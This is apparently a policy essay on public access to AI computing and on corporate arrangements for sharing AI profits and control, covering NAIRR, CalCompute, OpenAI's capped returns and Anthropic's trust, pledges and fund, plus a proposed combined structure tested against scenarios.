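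GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reported that the NAIRR, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new operations centre with a grant of $35 million over five years for coordination, training and support, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The computing comes from public supercomputers and more than 25 private partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years.

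Relying on donations from companies keeps the cost down but gives those companies some influence. A researcher might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about a company whose computing they need for their next project. Schneier on Security's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023) reported an early worry that the NAIRR would depend on the same commercial cloud providers that were building the leading models.

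Public money can come with political conditions too. GovExec reports that in April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some for deepfake detection. Researchers would be safer with several sources of computing, so that no single company or administration could shut them all off.

California's plan would avoid dependence on commercial clouds. Its CalCompute law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and train users. According to California Compute, a coalition that supports the plan, the law takes effect only when the legislature provides the money. The text of the law on Counsel Stack gives a 14-member consortium until January 1, 2027 to report on what the platform would cost, how to fund it, who should govern it and who could use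 it. CalCompute therefore had no operating record in early December 2026. If the state builds the platform, its chips will age quickly, and the legislature will have to keep paying to replace them.

Even generous public computing would not give researchers access to the most important systems. They can download Apertus or Kimi and study the weights, but the companies that own Claude and GPT keep those models' weights private. Researchers need a legal right of access or the company's permission to examine them.

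### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI's head of policy, Lehane (2025), compares AI to electricity and clean water and wants everyone to have useful tools for free, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". OpenAI kept this distinction in its April 2026 proposals. In the passage Noema quotes, the company accepted that safety may require controls on some systems and said that taking part in the economy should depend on AI that is useful, affordable and private. OpenAI (2026) repeated the point in June, backing policies for "affordable access to useful AI".

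Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, suspects that OpenAI's April document is a sales pitch. In it, OpenAI invites governments to subsidise access to AI and to speed up construction of the energy supply that the company needs. Salvaggio also points out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that included an earlier version of CalCompute.

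The self-interest is obvious, but the charge about CalCompute is weaker. Public computing was a small part of SB 1047, and OpenAI may have objected to the rest of the bill. By June 2026 the company was praising the safety rules in SB 53, the later California law that revived CalCompute, though it didn't mention public computing.

The most valuable part of Lehane's proposal may be the right to switch, which would let people take their data and preferences to another company. This would help anyone whose assistant has managed their email for years. A legislature could require it at little public cost, and it would weaken AI companies' hold on their customers, including OpenAI's.

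But the proposal is vague as a right. Lehane lists computing, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety, but he doesn't say how much use each person would get or who would hear their complaints. OpenAI could meet the promise of free, useful tools with the free version of ChatGPT it already offers.

### When useful AI is not enough

A useful model is enough when the quality of the result doesn't depend on which models other people use. A translated letter, for example, is no worse because a neighbor has a better model. A useful model may even be enough for Maria. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to those of other professors 75% of the time. If her landlord gave too little notice, a decent model will probably spot it, and the attorney's better model can't change that. But in a dispute over how to interpret the lease, that better model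 would put her at a disadvantage.

Security is a more serious case. Suppose a company restricts a model that is exceptionally good at finding holes in software. A hospital with only the public model will miss holes that an attacker with a stolen copy of the restricted model can find. Giving everybody the restricted model would also give it to more attackers.

Lehane's word "unmediated" allows a compromise. A security firm with access to the restricted model could scan and repair the hospital's systems, so the hospital would benefit without using the model itself. Legal aid offices could similarly use the model on behalf of tenants. OpenAI supports expanding "trusted access" of this kind for cyber defence.

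In 2026 the US government and the companies together chose which partners to trust with access, under rules the government refused to publish. A public guarantee would need published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and a way to appeal. It could also limit how far the public falls behind, for example by promising everyone the capabilities that customers with the best access had a year earlier, unless a regulator identified a specific danger. In recent years open models have usually caught up within a year, but no law requires anyone to release them.

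### Profits and a say

Guaranteed access gives people no share of AI companies' profits and no control over them. If Congress bought every American a $20-a-month subscription at the retail price, taxpayers would pay AI companies $82 billion a year, and the money might eventually reach their shareholders. A bulk discount or a levy on the companies would reduce this transfer. The programme might help a taqueria owner save her business, but it could also put a translator out of business by giving all her customers free AI.

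A voucher holder can change suppliers but can't vote on what any of them builds. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani and colleagues (2025) wrote about a right to AI months before Lehane, but theirs was a much more demanding right, under which people should help shape and govern the AI that affects them. They draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement, and on neighbourhood campaigns that won residents a say in planning their cities.

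A public option comes closer to this, because voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. Voters might decide that it should never advertise or sell people's data. But their authority would cover only the public service, so a private company could keep training a model that most voters thought too dangerous to build.

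## How companies could bind themselves to share

AI companies could promise to share their profits, or give up some of their power, without waiting for a law. A promise like this tends to become expensive just when it starts to matter, so its value depends on the answers to four questions:

- When does it bind the company?
- Who can change it?
- Who can enforce it?
- Does it give people money, votes or access?

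### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign one before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits, because a company that will probably never owe anything gives up little by signing.

They suggest bands like those of an income tax, but measured against world output, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the clause. World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that earned 2% of it would make $2.4 trillion and pay as follows:

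| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| From 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | 10.45% on average | $250.8 billion |

The 20% rate continues up to 10% of world output, and above that the company would give away half. Since no rate reaches 100%, the company always gains by earning more.

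The $250.8 billion would come to about $31 for everyone in the world, or about $310 for each of the poorest 800 million people. That could change many lives, but a 21% tax on the same profit would raise twice as much.

Payments under the clause would also start very late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its adjusted operating profit is about $7.4 billion a year, which would have to grow sixteenfold before Anthropic owed anything. A company that made $1.2 trillion a year would give away less than 1% of it. Hospitals could be paying monopoly prices long before then. O'Keefe and colleagues call their bands preliminary. Lower thresholds would start payments sooner, but fewer companies would sign.

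### Whether directors may sign it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could agree to the clause, and so to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars, despite their duty to act in their company's interest. Courts usually defer to directors' judgement about donations, and judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5 billion, which would have been absurd pay for a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 that they would be worth so much.

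*The Windfall Clause* uses a hypothetical company to show how little a promise to share extreme profits might cost. In 2019, the company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Allowing for the long wait and the low odds, the paper values the promise at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A plain 10% discount rate gives about $1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

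The promise costs much more once a windfall looks possible. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of earning 2% of world output every year, starting in about ten years. At the same discount rate, the promise would cost it about $48 billion today. Directors of an ordinary company would find that harder to defend as a donation. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

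### Taxes and evasion

One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that a clause could reduce a company's payments if its taxes rose. But a clause needs only the company's agreement, and its money can cross borders, so it could help the call-centre worker in Manila whom an American fund would leave out. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes might not capture enough of a monopoly's windfall, although the clause would capture even less on the suggested bands.

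O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies will get around the clause. The bands apply to each company that signs, which gives a very profitable company a reason to split up. Two companies that each earned 1% of world output would pay $21.6 billion in total, but would owe $250.8 billion as a single company. The contract could count companies with the same owners together. A company that spends its revenue on ever larger data centres, and so reports little profit, is harder to deal with.

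Someone outside the companies also needs the right to sue. If the only parties to the contract are AI companies, they can all agree to cancel it when payment is due. A charity or trustee with its own rights under the contract, including the right to inspect the accounts, would make the promise much firmer.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI made a stronger promise than the windfall clause and later withdrew it. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the company.

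OpenAI weakened the cap before removing it. It reportedly changed its terms in 2023 so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the new company. It also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

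Whether this was a bad trade for the foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, investors could have claimed all of it, whereas a 26% stake would give the foundation about $220 billion. At $1.35 trillion, the foundation would get the same amount either way. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps but gets $1.3 trillion from its shares. The foundation therefore does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is ordinarily successful, and worse in the extreme case the caps were meant for. Its actual stake is now somewhat below 26% because OpenAI has since sold more shares.

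The cap was vulnerable because OpenAI and its investors could both gain by removing it. OpenAI needed huge sums for computing, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure. Almost everyone else stood to benefit from the cap but had no part in the negotiations.

The foundation's control has outlasted the cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the non-profit give up control, but it dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and can take them to court. The foundation can still appoint and remove all the company's directors.

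At the time of the restructuring, though, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was mostly supervising itself. The foundation could also struggle to use its power against the company's management. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes how the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it also needed staff who would work without him and investors who would keep funding the company.

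### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's structure does more to divide control than to share money. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through their special share. One of the trust's four choices needs further approval.

The trust has places for five trustees, four of which were filled at the listing. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. A committee of Anthropic's board gets advance notice of their choices. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is joining that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

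This makes the trustees hard for investors to capture, but the public cannot remove them either. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes Anthropic's trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust does this mainly through the directors it chooses, because the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under the charter in force in early October, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene.

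The trust has a majority only when all four of its board seats are filled. When loops wrote, one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust's majority may also depend on Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees might side with the founders to protect the company's mission from bad trustees, or to protect the value of their own shares.

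Outsiders have even less power to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, so Anthropic's customers could not sue, nor could workers who had lost jobs to Claude. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and sue, but a court would probably defer to any reasonable balance the directors had chosen.

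### Whether giving away shares gives away control

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. Under the pledges, about $112 billion would go to good causes and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

The founders would keep their 50.1% of the general vote because it comes from their special share. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted. Donating shares does not always transfer their votes, either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold. The pledges therefore share the returns with recipients the founders choose, but do not change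 who controls the company.

The pledges might still affect how the founders use their control. If a safety delay lowers the share price by $1, a founder with 240 million shares loses $240 million, and one with 48 million loses $48 million. Both are large sums, but the second founder has less reason to rush. But charities that hold billions of dollars in Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticise the company.

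A pledge like this is also hard to enforce. Unless a founder has signed a binding agreement with a charity, no specific party can sue if the gift never arrives.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three founders have been in the company that holds it for 90 days in a row. The board would then split into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The trust would keep its seats.

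### A fund that Anthropic still owns

In October 2026 Anthropic also set aside 5% of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups of people (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund's 846.8 million non-voting shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. OpenAI reportedly offered the US government the same percentage of its own shares.

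According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the filing lets the board add up to 2% more to the fund, or nothing, each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone and mostly stays there for several months. Starting from $83, the first milestone is $124.50 and the second is about $187.

Anthropic owns the fund outright. Until the board approves a separate governance structure, it decides who gets the money, and the fund may sell the shares or transfer them to somebody else. The money is set aside for charity, but Anthropic can still change its mind about how to use it. In its accounts, Anthropic does not count these shares as outstanding while the fund holds them.

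Anthropic could make the commitment much firmer by giving the shares permanently to an outside trust with a written purpose. It has promised to publish more about the fund's governance.

### Purpose trusts

A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim instead of for named people. In 2022 the family of Patagonia's founder put all the clothing company's voting shares, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust that exists to protect the company's values. The other 98%, which have no votes, went to a non-profit that spends the company's surplus profits on the environment.

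Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts as an alternative to Senator Sanders's fund. It supports the fund's aim of taking AI away from wealthy investors, but argues that a large government stake probably wouldn't produce good results given the current state of American democracy. Several trusts with different aims could coexist, so no single president or party would control them all.

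Suppose five trusts each held 10% of an AI company's voting shares. One might exist for displaced workers, another for medical research and a third for safety. If the safety trust wanted to delay a model, it would have to persuade some of the others, and the medical trust might oppose the delay because the model could help find new drugs. The trusts would at least be arguing about public purposes. But if they could not agree, the private holders of the other half would decide.

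A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiary who can sue the trustees for doing a bad job, so the trust document usually has to name someone who can. The document also sets out who picks the trustees, which may matter more than the trust's stated aim. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust whose trustees pick their own successors. A different design could let unions, universities or randomly chosen citizens appoint some of the trustees.

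Purpose trusts also need to acquire shares. The Chouinard family owned Patagonia and could give its shares away. But most shares in a listed AI company belong to investors who paid for them, so the trusts would have to buy them, receive them as gifts or rely on a compulsory transfer like the one in the Sanders bill.

The structures compare as follows:

| Structure | When it binds | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What it gives |
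| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause | Above 0.1% of world output | The parties to the contract | Anyone the contract gives that right | Money |
| OpenAI's former cap | After investors reached their limit | OpenAI and its investors, under state supervision | The non-profit and two attorneys general | Money |
| OpenAI Foundation | Now | The foundation's board, under state supervision | Two attorneys general | Money and control of the board, for the foundation |
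| Anthropic's trust | When directors are chosen | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Mainly the trustees | Votes, for the trustees |
| Founders' pledges | When the founders give | Each founder | Nobody, without a binding gift agreement | Money |
| Anthropic's fund | When the board pays out | Anthropic's board | Nobody outside Anthropic, so far | Money |
| Purpose trust | Once it owns shares | Whoever the trust document names, or a court | An enforcer named in the document | Money, votes or both |

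### A combined arrangement

None of these structures guarantees anyone access to AI. A stronger arrangement could combine parts of them with a duty to serve and a golden share:

1. **Private operation.** The company's own board and managers run it, set its prices and decide what to build.
2. **A permanent public claim.** An independent citizens' trust holds 10% of the shares, without votes, and can never give them back. The company owes it more shares if it issues new ones to insiders below the market price.
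3. **A duty to serve.** The company publishes its terms, treats similar customers alike, gives a year's notice before withdrawing a model and explains any refusal. Customers can sue.
4. **A narrow veto.** An independent public body can block a sale of the company, a transfer of its weights, or any change to the public claim, the duty or the veto. It has 60 days to decide and has to publish its reasons.

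At Anthropic's listing price, the public claim would be worth $150 billion. A 5% annual payout from the trust would give each American about $22 a year. Companies would probably accept these terms only if the law required it, if they needed government permission for something, or if they signed while the cost still seemed small.

The company would write the terms into both its charter and a contract with the citizens' trust, so that neither the company nor the trust could cancel them alone. Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that damage its particular rights, even if the shares otherwise carry no votes. Companies have sometimes used mergers to get around such protections, so the charter would have to cover mergers explicitly.

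#### A price rise

The accounting firm pays $3 for work worth $10 because the owner of the best model has a rival that keeps the price down. If the rival closes, the owner raises its price to $10.

The duty to serve guarantees that the accounting firm pays no more than similar customers, but it doesn't prevent the $7 increase. If all of that increase is profit, corporate tax takes $1.47, and the citizens' trust has a claim to 10% of the remaining $5.53, or about 55 cents. The public gets back roughly $2 of the $7, and the firm may receive none of that. The trust would even have a financial reason to support the increase.

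A price cap that applied only when no comparable model was on sale would fill this gap, though a regulator would have to decide what counts as comparable. A public model good enough for the firm to use would also limit the increase.

#### A demand for political favours

Suppose that, shortly before an election, a White House official asks the company to cut off the opposition party and make its assistant more flattering about the president.

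The company can answer that the opposition party would sue and probably win, since the duty to serve forbids singling out a customer. The official cannot replace the directors, because the public's shares have no votes. The veto does not cover what the assistant tells people.

The official can still threaten the company in other ways. In June 2026 two of Anthropic's models went offline because of a single letter, and no promise in a company's charter could have prevented that. The veto might become a threat too if the company needed approval for a merger and the president could dismiss the people who decide. Requiring published reasons and a deadline would make it more awkward to trade approval for favours, but the two sides could still do so in private. Extending the veto to new models would give the public more say over dangerous ones, but it would also let officials demand favours at every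 release.

Answers that flatter the government would probably be the easiest favour for a company to grant. No customer would lose access, so nobody would have an obvious case against the company, and a company that wanted the government's goodwill might offer them without being asked. Outside researchers could test the assistant for political slant before and after the election. They could show that its answers had changed but still be unable to prove why.

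#### A change of owners

Finally, suppose the founders retire and a technology billionaire wants to buy all the voting shares. The public body can refuse. If it agrees, the company must still pay 10% of its returns to the citizens' trust and serve its customers. This is better than a founder's personal promise, which would not bind the buyer.

But the new owner could shift the company's profits to another business it owns. Suppose the company makes a profit of $10 billion a year, of which the trust's share is $1 billion. The owner's other business then charges it $8 billion a year, nominally for licences. The company's profit falls to $2 billion and the trust's share to $200 million. The trust could sue over an unfair deal between a company and its controlling owner if it had good lawyers and could see the accounts. A rule that such deals need the trust's consent would protect it better.

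The owner could also start a separate company, hire the researchers and train the next model there. The veto would keep the old weights in the original company, but within a year or so few customers would want them. The contract could extend the public claim and the duty to serve to any AI company with the same owner. But California law would let the researchers leave to found a competitor of their own, and the contract could not cover that company.
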